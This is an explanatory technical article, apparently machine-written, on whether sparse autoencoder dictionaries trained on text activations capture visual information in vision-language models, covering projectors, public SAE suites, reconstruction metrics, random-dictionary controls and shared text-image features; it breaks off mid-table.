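# Whether sparse dictionaries trained on text capture visual information in multimodal models

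## How images enter a language model, and what a sparse dictionary is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in words. Internally, it computes with activations, which are long vectors of numbers that nobody can read directly. A sparse dictionary makes activations easier to interpret by expressing each one as a combination of a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions are called features, and most large public dictionaries include a short English label for each one.

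Those public dictionaries were fitted almost entirely to activations collected while a language model processed text. Many of the models people now want to inspect also take images, and it is far from obvious that a dictionary fitted to text still describes what a model has taken from a photograph. Whether it does depends on how the image enters the language model, what the developers trained to make that possible, and what data the dictionary was fitted to.

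### From a photograph to an answer

The usual design follows LLaVA, a 2023 vision-language model that many later models copied. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a small model of this type in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. Suppose a user submits a photograph of a cat on a sofa and asks what animal it shows.

The photograph goes first to a vision encoder, a separate network for images. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides the photograph into a 16-by-16 grid of square patches and returns one vector per patch, 256 in all. It also returns a vector for the whole picture, which Venhoff and colleagues leave out. The encoder passes information between patches, so a vector from the corner of the picture can also carry information about the cat in the middle.

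These vectors do not have the length that the language model expects, and they come from a network with its own way of encoding things. A projector converts them. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, write this step as

$$e_v = P_\theta(v), \qquad v \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D_v}, \quad e_v \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D_{llm}}$$

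where $N$ is the number of patches, $D_v$ the length of the encoder's vectors, $D_{llm}$ the length of the language model's, and $P_\theta$ the projector with its trainable weights $\theta$. In both studies the projector is linear: it multiplies every patch vector by the same matrix, one patch at a time.

The projector outputs image tokens, which take places in the input sequence just as words do. In the model of Venhoff and colleagues, the 256 image tokens come directly after the marker that opens the sequence, followed by the tokens of the question. A word enters the language model as a vector from a fixed table with one row for each vocabulary entry, whereas an image token can be any vector the projector produces. Nothing in the design requires that vector to lie near the vector of a word.

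The language model then applies the same layers to every position. Each position has a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Attention moves information between positions, and in this type of model it does so only from earlier positions to later ones. Because the image tokens come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question, but it can use the image when it processes the question. At the last position, the model predicts the next word, "cat", and continues generating from there.

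Image content can therefore be in two places: the image-token positions, where it enters the language model, and the text positions, which receive some of it through attention. A dictionary that works at one may fail at the other. There are usually far more image-token positions than text positions. In experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and larger model, *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a 24 by 24 grid of patches for an image of 336 by 336 pixels. A short question has perhaps a dozen tokens.

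### Frozen, fine-tuned and natively multimodal models

Some developers train more of this system on images than others, so the relationship between a text-trained dictionary and the model varies too.

Venhoff and colleagues froze both the vision encoder and the language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only the projector, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. They froze the language model so that a dictionary made for it would remain a valid description of its text features. Freezing it also forces the projector to express pictures in terms that the model already has from text.

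That argument is weaker for images than for text. Unchanged weights guarantee that the same text still produces the same activations, but image tokens may produce activations far from anything in the dictionaries' training data. There is also a small mismatch between the models. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind made mainly from the base versions of Gemma 2, whereas the vision-language model contains the instruction-tuned version. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that this substitution makes little difference on chat text.

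Freezing the language model seems to lower performance. On GQA, a test of questions about pictures, the frozen model answered 39.6% correctly, against 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose developers also trained the language model. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the frozen model scored 72.6% and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87%. Freezing is not the only difference between them, since LLaVA-1.5-7B is more than twice as large. The frozen model beat the first LLaVA on some tests.

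It is more common to fine-tune a finished language model on images together with the projector. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar et al., 2026) studies three models made this way. LLaVA-MORE is based on Llama-3.1-8B, PaliGemma 2 on Gemma-2-2B, and InternVL3.5-2B on Qwen3-1.7B. Each base model has a public suite of dictionaries trained on text, but those dictionaries describe the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can leave a direction unchanged, rotate it, or give it a new use, and the dictionary's label for it stays the same in every case. The labels may therefore be unreliable even at text positions.

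A third group of models learned from text and images together from early on. It includes the 4B, 12B and 27B sizes of Gemma 3 (the two smaller sizes take only text) and, according to its developers, Qwen3.5. The Qwen Team presented Qwen3.5 in February 2026 under the title "Towards native multimodal agents", which *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) lists among its references. For a model like this, the makers of a dictionary can collect activations from the same weights that an auditor will inspect, rather than from an ancestor model. However, a dictionary trained on text may lack features for directions that the model uses only for images.

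### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a sparse dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes one activation vector and tries to rebuild it. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers. Lieberum and colleagues define the two halves of the network as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, one per feature, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Most of them are zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each feature thus has two parts, a detector in the encoder that decides when it is active and a direction in the decoder that it contributes when it is. (Lieberum and colleagues call these entries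 "latents", to keep them apart from whatever features the model may really have.)

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, $S$, penalises the use of many features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. SAE variants differ in the function $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity.

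- **ReLU.** The original version sets negative values to zero and takes for $S$ the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). This makes the network pay for strong activations as well as for numerous ones.
- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active features is fixed in advance and the loss needs no sparsity term.
- **JumpReLU.** Each feature has its own threshold, which training adjusts; a value below it becomes zero and a value above it passes unchanged. $S$ is simply the count of active features (the L0 penalty). A count has no useful slope for training to follow, so the method works with an approximate gradient.

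A JumpReLU dictionary can activate more features on one vector than on another, so an image token that fits it badly may produce a long, diffuse list of features. A TopK dictionary with $K = 50$ activates at most 50 features on any vector, so the length of the list can't be used to detect a bad fit.

In all three variants, the loss is computed only on activations from the training data, so training on text does not push the network to learn a feature for a direction that is common in pictures but absent from text. The choice of training data matters even within text. Lieberum and colleagues tested their dictionaries on different parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and measured how much worse the language model predicted the next word when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. The dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl,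 the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries did poorly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. If a change of language makes the dictionaries less accurate, there is good reason for caution when applying them to projected image patches.

### Where feature labels come from

Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so a researcher names a direction by looking at the passages that activate it. Google DeepMind (2024) gives the example of a direction that is active on one word in each of several figures of speech, such as "nail" when someone hits the nail on the head. The obvious label for it is "idioms".

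Millions of features are too many to label by hand. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method in which a program collects text contexts where a feature is strongly active and asks a stronger language model to summarise in a short phrase what they share. For Gemma Scope, that stronger model was GPT-4o-mini, according to *Making LLMs Explainable*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Many of the resulting labels are on the website Neuronpedia, where anyone can look up a feature by its number.

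Researchers can also score a feature's label. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to the first collection, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) show a language model some sequences that activate a feature and some that do not, and have it write an explanation, which serves as the label. They then give the model this explanation with a shuffled list of sequences and ask which ones activate the feature. The explanation scores well if the model sorts the list correctly. Features that are active less often tend to score slightly better.

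This procedure uses only text, both in the examples used to produce the label and in those used to test it. Kravets and colleagues quote a label whose wording reflects this, "terms and concepts related to birds". A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active on documents. The score does not measure whether the feature also responds to a photograph of a heron.

Deng and colleagues also describe a contrastive method that doesn't require labels. A researcher compares average feature activations on examples that have some property with those on examples that lack it, and keeps the features with the largest difference. In principle, a researcher could do the same with two sets of images. But the method finds features for a property chosen in advance, so an auditor who does not yet know what to look for still needs the labels.

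### The public suites and what went into them

A suite is a set of dictionaries for one family of models, usually with a separate dictionary for each layer. These are the main public ones:

| Suite | Language models | Type | Training data | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | JumpReLU | 4 to 16 billion tokens of text per dictionary | none |
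| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | SlimPajama, a text corpus | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | Gemma 3's type of pretraining text, then chats | none |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven models from Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK | 0.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining data | unstated |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3: 1.7B and 4B, some layers of 8B | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu, educational web text | none |

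He, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the last suite, and their paper, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, is the source for its details and those of Llama Scope. Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 take only text, so it is unsurprising that their suites include no images. The most relevant entries are the two suites for models that do take images.

According to the documentation, McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on activations from text with the same distribution as the text part of Gemma 3's pretraining data. For the chat versions of the models, they then fine-tuned the dictionaries on conversations that combined user prompts from two open datasets with answers from the Gemma models. The training data included no image tokens, and the reported evaluations also use text. Using Gemma Scope 2 to read the image-token positions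 when Gemma 3 processes a photograph therefore goes beyond both the training data and the published tests, even though the dictionary and model match exactly.

It is less clear whether Qwen-Scope's dictionaries were trained only on text. Deng and colleagues say only that they sampled from "in-house pretraining data", and Alibaba Cloud's announcement adds that the sample was 0.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data of the corresponding models. Four of the seven models belong to the Qwen3.5 series, which is natively multimodal, so their pretraining data could include images. However, neither account of the training data mentions image tokens, and the applications that Deng and colleagues present all concern text: unwanted switches of language, toxic passages, endless repetition, and overlap between benchmarks. The dictionaries were probably trained on text alone, but the Qwen Team has not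 confirmed this.

Groups working on newer vision-language models have trained their own dictionaries, on a much smaller scale than Gemma Scope 2. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (October 2026) uses 8,192 features at a single layer in each of two models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* uses one dictionary of 32,768 features at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five models, at three sites per layer, with up to about 256,000 features in each of these dictionaries, and some of its other dictionaries have a million.

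### What reuse would save

Researchers want to apply text-trained suites to images largely because training new suites is expensive. The first Gemma Scope contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million features. Lieberum and colleagues report that it took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The project also saved about 20 pebibytes of data to disk. Eight billion activations from one site in a single layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. For the successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much, and over a trillion trained parameters.

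Labelling the features takes additional work. Kravets and colleagues estimate that new labels for Gemma-2-2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model. The figure is plausible because the model has 26 layers, and the narrowest dictionaries in the suite have 16,384 features each. With one for each layer, the residual stream alone has about 426,000 features.

Kravets and colleagues conclude from these figures that adapting the dictionaries to images requires prohibitive resources, but this overstates the computation needed. The 20% figure covers training from a random start for several sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for three layers of the 27B model, while someone with a narrower question may need only one layer. Adapting an existing dictionary also takes much less computation than training a new one. Batra and colleagues started from the public suites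 and continued training on activations from only 50,000 image-question pairs.

The work of labeling features is harder to reduce. Once training has shifted the features, every old label needs checking, and this is difficult for features that respond to pictures. Kravets and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on pictures of dogs. It may stand for dogs in general, for one breed, or for what the dog is doing, and the pictures alone may not be enough to tell which.

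## What it means for a dictionary to capture visual information

A dictionary can capture visual information in at least four senses. Recognition means that a feature with the right meaning is active when the image shows its concept. Reconstruction means that the active features add up to approximately the original activation. Decodability means that a classifier can identify what is in the image from the feature values alone. Causal use means that changing a feature changes the model's answer about the image. A dictionary can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

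### A toy dictionary

For example, a model's activations might have three numbers, and a dictionary trained on text might have two features: "dog" on the first axis and "outdoors" on the second. Each feature's detector outputs the number on that feature's axis. The dictionary has no feature for the third axis because text produces very little activation along it.

A sentence about a dog in a park produces the activation (3, 1, 0.5). The dictionary gives "dog" at 3 and "outdoors" at 1, and rebuilds the activation as (3, 1, 0). A photograph of the same scene produces an image token (3, 1, 4). The dictionary gives exactly the same two features at the same strengths, and both are correct. The share of the squared length that each reconstruction loses is very different:

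$$\frac{0.5^2}{3^2+1^2+0.5^2}=\frac{0.25}{10.25}\approx 2\%, \qquad \frac{4^2}{3^2+1^2+4^2}=\frac{16}{26}\approx 62\%$$

So recognition is perfect on the photograph, but reconstruction is poor. The lost 62% might be the dog's colour, its place in the frame, or a constant that every image token has. The list of active features alone doesn't show what is missing, or even that anything is missing.

The third axis can also cause false firings. For example, text might use a fourth axis for contract law, and the dictionary might have a feature for it whose detector tilts slightly toward the third axis, with a cosine of 0.3. On the sentence about the dog, the tilt adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the feature's activation, too little to matter. On an image token with a component of size 10 on the third axis, it adds 10 × 0.3 = 3. That makes "contract law" as strongly active as "dog", even though the photograph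 contains no contract. Training on text does almost nothing to correct the tilt, because the third component is always small in text.

A cosine of 0.3 would be unusual between unrelated directions in a real model. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a longer component needs less overlap. If its length is 40, a cosine of 0.075 produces an input of 3, and two or three of 16,384 random directions would reach that cosine by chance.

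### Recognition

The usual measure of recognition is the matching rate, for which a judge model compares the labels of the most active features with the image. This measure needs a control for chance matches, because a label such as "people" fits many photographs. The simplest control is to show the judge the same labels with a different image and count how often they still fit.

At text positions, a feature may also respond to the question rather than the picture. Batra and colleagues tested for this by keeping the text fixed and replacing the image with another one, with plain grey, or with random pixels. On grey images, features they had selected for reading text in pictures lost 36.8% of their average activation, features for unsafe content lost 21.8%, and features for spatial relations lost only 8.3%. All three groups do depend on the image, as Batra and colleagues conclude, but the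 spatial features kept more than 90% of their activation on grey images, so most of it probably came from the words. These features belong to dictionaries retrained on the multimodal models, so the percentages don't apply to an unmodified text-trained dictionary, though the same control can be used to test one.

Testers also need images that lack the concept, because a feature that is always active will pass any test that uses only images containing it. Batra and colleagues trained a comparison dictionary from a random start on activations from LLaVA-MORE and picked the ten features that their statistical test associated most strongly with spatial questions. All ten were active on every sample of VSR, a test of true-or-false statements about where things are in a picture. They failed the causal test, since removing them one at a time changed accuracy by an average of +0.22 points and never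 by more than 1.4.

Recognition can also be more or less specific. Kravets and colleagues point out that a text-trained dictionary can be used to label only the concepts it has features for, and a rare concept may activate a broader feature instead. If a photograph of a heron activates a "birds" feature, a judge will count a match, even though the model may have identified the species.

### Reconstruction, and why raw error misleads

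The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, which is their average squared distance from their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. On data unlike the training data, the FVU can go well above 1. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU.

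Venhoff et al. and Kravets et al. report only the numerator, the squared error, at image-token positions, and this depends on the length of the activations. Multiplying the toy text token by ten, to (30, 10, 5), raises its squared error to 25, more than the photograph's 16, although the dictionary still loses only 2% of the text token. Dividing the photograph's token by ten lowers its error to 0.16, less than the original text token's 0.25, although 62% of the photograph's token is still missing.

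Image and text activations do differ in length, often by a lot. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured both at the point where they enter the language model:

| Model | Average length of image tokens | Average length of text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 |

In LLaVA-1.5, the ratio of image token length to text token length is 37, so the same relative loss gives a squared error about 1,400 times as large for images as for text. In KimiVL, it would be about 32 times as large. Lengths also vary within one model. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports lengths from 10 to 1,000 for image tokens and from 0.3 to 1 for text tokens.

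The difference may not always go this way. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that the first layer of the 10B version of PaliGemma 2 changes text tokens by about 200 on average and image tokens by about 50. Text tokens receive larger updates until around layer 25, where the updates to image tokens become about as large. Raw error could therefore make image reconstruction look worse than it is in one model and better in another, and a curve of raw error across layers partly reflects changes in vector length.

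Length affects the detectors as well, because the thresholds in a text-trained JumpReLU dictionary suit the lengths of text activations. If an image token is ten times as long as a text token, every accidental overlap with a detector is ten times as large too, and many more features will cross their thresholds. The language model is less sensitive to this. In the common design that Li and colleagues analyse, each layer normalises a copy of the residual stream before computing with it:

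$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F(\text{Norm}(h^{(l)}))$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and $F$ is what the layer computes. A vector with a very large norm can produce a dense, confusing list of features even when the layer's own computation is fairly normal. Any report of fit should therefore include density alongside FVU, and the tester should check whether rescaling the image tokens to the norm of text tokens changes either number.

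FVU can be high even when the dictionary has lost nothing that distinguishes one image from another. Suppose that every image token in the toy model has a 4 on the third axis, that half of the tokens have "dog" at 3 and the others at 0, and that "outdoors" is independently 1 or 0 equally often. The variance is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and the squared error is always 16, so the FVU is 6.4. Subtracting the average error from every token would bring the FVU to zero. A high FVU at image-token positions may therefore reflect a constant offset between images and text. Measuring how much of the error is the same for every image would help test this. The variance should also come from image tokens alone, because if text tokens are included, the distance between the two groups increases the denominator and makes the fit look better than it is.

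The natural control for reconstruction is text with the same content. Venhoff and colleagues built this control by putting the answer to each question about an image in a text prompt, as information to consider, and running the prompt through the same language model. If the dictionary reconstructs the image tokens about as well as it does this text, images pose no special difficulty.

A more demanding test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and lets the model continue. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Line of Sight*, using joint dictionaries for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. When they replaced only the activations at the image tokens, the model's accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures fell slightly. When they replaced the activations at every position, accuracy fell almost to chance, probably because the questions differed from the captions in the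 dictionaries' training data. The small drop for image tokens should be compared with the drop from deleting those tokens, because even deleting them in the second half of a model like this one may do little harm.

Even a good FVU on the right data doesn't establish that the features mean anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, using the correct number of features and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance (an FVU of 0.29), but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The best, TopK, recovered 43%.

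### Decodability and the random dictionary

To test decodability, a researcher trains a classifier on the feature values and measures its accuracy on new images, as *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) does with the CIFAR-100 image collection. High accuracy is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence that the dictionary has captured visual information.

Suppose that $R$ is a matrix of random numbers with $M$ rows and $n$ columns, where $n$ is the length of the activation and $M$ is larger. Such a matrix almost certainly loses no information, so there is another matrix $R^{+}$ that undoes it, with $R^{+}R = I$. Any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the activation $x$ then has an exact equivalent on the random values $Rx$:

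$$w^\top x = (w^\top R^{+})(Rx)$$

If a linear classifier can predict an image's class from the activation, one can also predict it from an arbitrary projection of that activation. An SAE also sets most values to zero, so the equivalence is no longer exact, but with many thousands of features, some of the surviving values will correlate with almost any class. In the toy example, if cat photographs have a component of 10 on the third axis and dog photographs have none, the "contract law" feature separates cats from dogs perfectly, even though its label has nothing to do with either.

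The control is a random dictionary with the same number of features and the same sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues ran this comparison on text, mainly with activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three variants. In one, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another, they froze the detector directions. In the third, "soft-frozen" variant, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

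They then picked the single best feature for each of various concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a passage, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. With about 225 features active, the ordinary SAE reached an accuracy of 0.70, the version with random decoder directions also reached 0.70, and the one with random detectors reached 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50. Evidence that training found meaningful directions would therefore have to come from the margin over the random dictionary, not from the accuracy alone.

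Korznikov and colleagues extend the criticism to the other standard tests. Soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.88 on automatic label quality, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and about the same as ordinary ones on a test of editing facts by changing features. But a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn, so these results are less damaging than they look. With fully random decoder directions, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6, and explained variance in a JumpReLU SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Those tests can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, at least roughly, which the classifier test mostly could not.

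For images, the same protocol would compare the text-trained dictionary with a random dictionary of equal size on the same image-token activations, using a classifier on the raw activations as an upper limit. If the text-trained dictionary beats the random one, its features line up with visual categories better than chance. Without that comparison, the accuracy may only reflect how well the vision encoder already separates the categories.

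### Causal use

Information can be easy to decode from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it to answer. Rajaram and colleagues averaged the image-token activations in LLaVA-NeXT and trained linear classifiers to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet categories the image belonged to. The classifiers did well throughout the model, but setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. Coherence is a lenient test, because a coherent description can be wrong, but steering at image-token positions also had less effect in deeper layers. A feature that correctly identifies the object at an image-token position in a late layer may therefore describe something the model no longer uses.

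The direct test is to change the feature and see whether the model's answer changes. In the toy example, ablating "dog" turns (3, 1, 4) into (0, 1, 4). If the model stops mentioning a dog, its answer depended on that direction. If it still mentions one, the third component may hold a second copy of the dog information that the dictionary doesn't describe. Steering towards "dog" when the picture shows an empty field is a weaker test, because it shows that the model can use the direction but not that photographs ever produce it.

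Either test needs a random feature and a task on which accuracy should not change as controls. Batra and colleagues used both on PaliGemma 2. Removing their selected spatial features one at a time, and only at text positions, lowered VSR accuracy by 12.3 points on average and accuracy on general questions about pictures by 0.1. Removing random features from the same layers lowered VSR accuracy by about 0.5 points. When they selected features only by how much more often they were active on spatial questions, VSR accuracy fell further, by 15.1 points, but accuracy on general questions fell by 25.9, so removing those features had damaged the model as a whole.

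A direction with the right meaning in text can also fail the causal test on images. Rajaram and colleagues steered a model's descriptions from one category towards another by adding the difference between the two categories' average image activations at all image-token positions. With "pizza" as the target, the model described a farm with hay bales as a picnic. Directions built for the same kind of change from the category names, using either the model's output vocabulary or its activations on the words, did no better than random vectors. Directions built from single words are cruder than the features of a good dictionary, so text-trained features might still work, but their effect on image tokens needs to be tested separately.

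A failed test, however, may only mean that the researcher changed the wrong positions. Kravets and colleagues trained projectors to fit a text dictionary and report that the labels transferred with all three vision encoders they tried. They then subtracted a concept at the patches that covered an object, in 100 images. This failed 4 times with the encoder DINOv2 and 78 times with CLIP. They attribute the CLIP failures to the way CLIP spreads information about an object across the picture, so that the patch with the most active "cat" feature may not contain the cat. If so, the CLIP model may well use its "cat" feature at patches that the experiment did not change.

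## Features that respond to one concept in both text and images

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries using only text activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Some of the features also responded to images, which supported the idea of using a text-trained dictionary to read images. For example, one feature was active on both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and an image of it.

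A shared feature responds to the same concept in both text and images. But a dictionary can have thousands of shared features and still describe very little of what a typical picture contains.

### The image-responsive features of Claude 3 Sonnet

The three dictionaries, which have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, describe the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On text, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the largest dictionary's features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were.

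Templeton and colleagues examined four features closely: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, monuments and tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. All four were also active on relevant images. Two features related to computer security gave more surprising results. One, which is active on vulnerabilities in code, responded to images of people bypassing security measures. The other, which is active on discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a system), responded to images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside, and advertisements for keyloggers, which record what someone types. The advertisements are weaker evidence than the cameras because they usually contain words, and the feature may have responded to those.

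Templeton and colleagues picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They built one tool to find images that strongly activate a given feature and another to find the features that are active on a given image. Some features were strongly active on many images regardless of what the images showed, so when using the second tool they discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. After this filtering, the top features for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge were the Golden Gate Bridge feature, two features for places in San Francisco and its phone numbers, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

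The quality of this list depends on the filter. Without it, the most active features would have included unspecific ones. The filter also removes any accurate feature that the two pictures share.

### A few shared features, or most of the picture?

Hand-picked examples can establish that shared features exist, but they are weak evidence of how common those features are. If only one in a thousand of the 12 million working features were shared, there would still be 12,000 from which to choose striking examples, even if all the rest were inactive on images or active on the wrong ones.

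Measuring coverage requires a matching rate and a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for image tokens, both computed on randomly chosen images. Templeton and colleagues report neither, and their figure of 65% of variance explained is for text. Outsiders cannot run the missing tests on Claude 3 Sonnet because the model is proprietary.

Coverage is incomplete even for text. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept has its own feature depends heavily on how often people write about it. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. A concept without its own feature may still be captured, because several broader features can together identify it. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in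 New York state" would be enough for New York City. But the dependence on written frequency is a problem for images, which contain many things that people rarely write down, such as the exact position of a cup on a table.

Templeton and colleagues call image activations "dramatically off-distribution" for their dictionaries and count the successful examples as a reason for optimism. But they describe the observation as very preliminary and list the lack of images in the training data among the study's limitations.

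### What it takes to mean the same thing

It is not enough for a feature to be active on one good photograph. It should be active on its concept in both modalities and silent on near misses in both, and changing it should have the same effect on the model's output. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, the tests might look like this:

| Requirement | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the concept | descriptions of the bridge in several languages | the bridge from different angles, in sun and in fog |
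| Silent on near misses | Golden Gate Park, the Bay Bridge | other red suspension bridges, such as the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon |
| Same effect on output | without the feature, the model can't say which bridge a passage describes | without the feature, the model can't name the bridge in a photograph |

Most of the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet comes from text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. To check for false positives, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, including this one, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations fitted the features' labels very well. Weaker ones fitted less closely, and the bridge feature was weakly active on similar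 bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The rated activations came from the text used to train the dictionaries, so they don't show what counts as a weak activation on an image token, whose activation vector may be much longer than a text token's.

To test how features affect output, Templeton and colleagues set them to unusually high values. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the transit feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Both examples used text prompts. The corresponding image test would remove the bridge feature while the model answers a question about a photograph of the bridge.

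A little geometry shows why a feature can meet one of these requirements and fail another. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) treats each concept as having one direction for images and another for text:

$$x_{\text{image}} = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad x_{\text{text}} = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are its unit-length image and text directions. The paper applies this description to models like CLIP, which place images and captions in the same space, but the description also works as a simplification of a residual stream.

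Consider a single concept and a text-trained feature that has learned its text direction $\psi$ perfectly, and ignore the detector's threshold. Let $c$ be the cosine between $\phi$ and $\psi$. A text token with the concept at strength $z$ activates the feature at $z$. An image token with the same strength activates it at only $cz$, and the feature then contributes $cz\psi$ to the reconstruction. The share of the concept's squared length that the reconstruction misses is

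$$\frac{\lVert z\phi - cz\psi\rVert^2}{\lVert z\phi\rVert^2} = 1 - c^2$$

With a cosine of 0.5, the feature is half as active as on text, and the reconstruction misses 75% of the concept. But if the concept's component is also ten times as large in the image token, which it might be because image tokens often have large norms, a cosine of 0.1 makes the feature exactly as active as on text, while the reconstruction misses 99% of the concept. The feature's label would be correct and its activation would look normal, but removing the feature would leave almost all of the concept in place and might not change the model's answer.

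*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) gives some reason to expect a gap between the two directions. It reports that concepts extracted from models like CLIP tend to be active only on images or only on text, even though those models were trained specifically to align the two. To address this, the paper adds a penalty to dictionary training that encourages a concept to have consistent energy (roughly, strength) in both modalities. Training on text alone does not encourage this, so a text-trained dictionary has shared features only if the language model and its projector have already brought the directions together, or by coincidence, as with the accidental overlaps in the toy dictionary.

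### Dolphins, clouds and cloud computing

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Are SAE Features from the Base Model Still Meaningful to LLaVA?*, give a more systematic set of examples from an open model. They used a LLaVA-type model from Intel that contains the first-generation Gemma 2B and turns every image into 576 image tokens. The dictionaries were public, text-trained ones for the original Gemma 2B, with 16,384 features per layer. The images were 100 from each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100.

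Like the Anthropic team, they first had to remove features that appeared on too many images. They discarded any feature with more than 1,000 occurrences among the 10,000 images, then looked at which of the remaining features appeared most often in each category. These are the top features for four categories, with the number of images out of 100:

| Layer | Dolphin | Skyscraper | Boy | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
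| 0 | cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | real estate listings and office spaces (11) | sports teams and community organisations (17) | possessive pronouns (4) |
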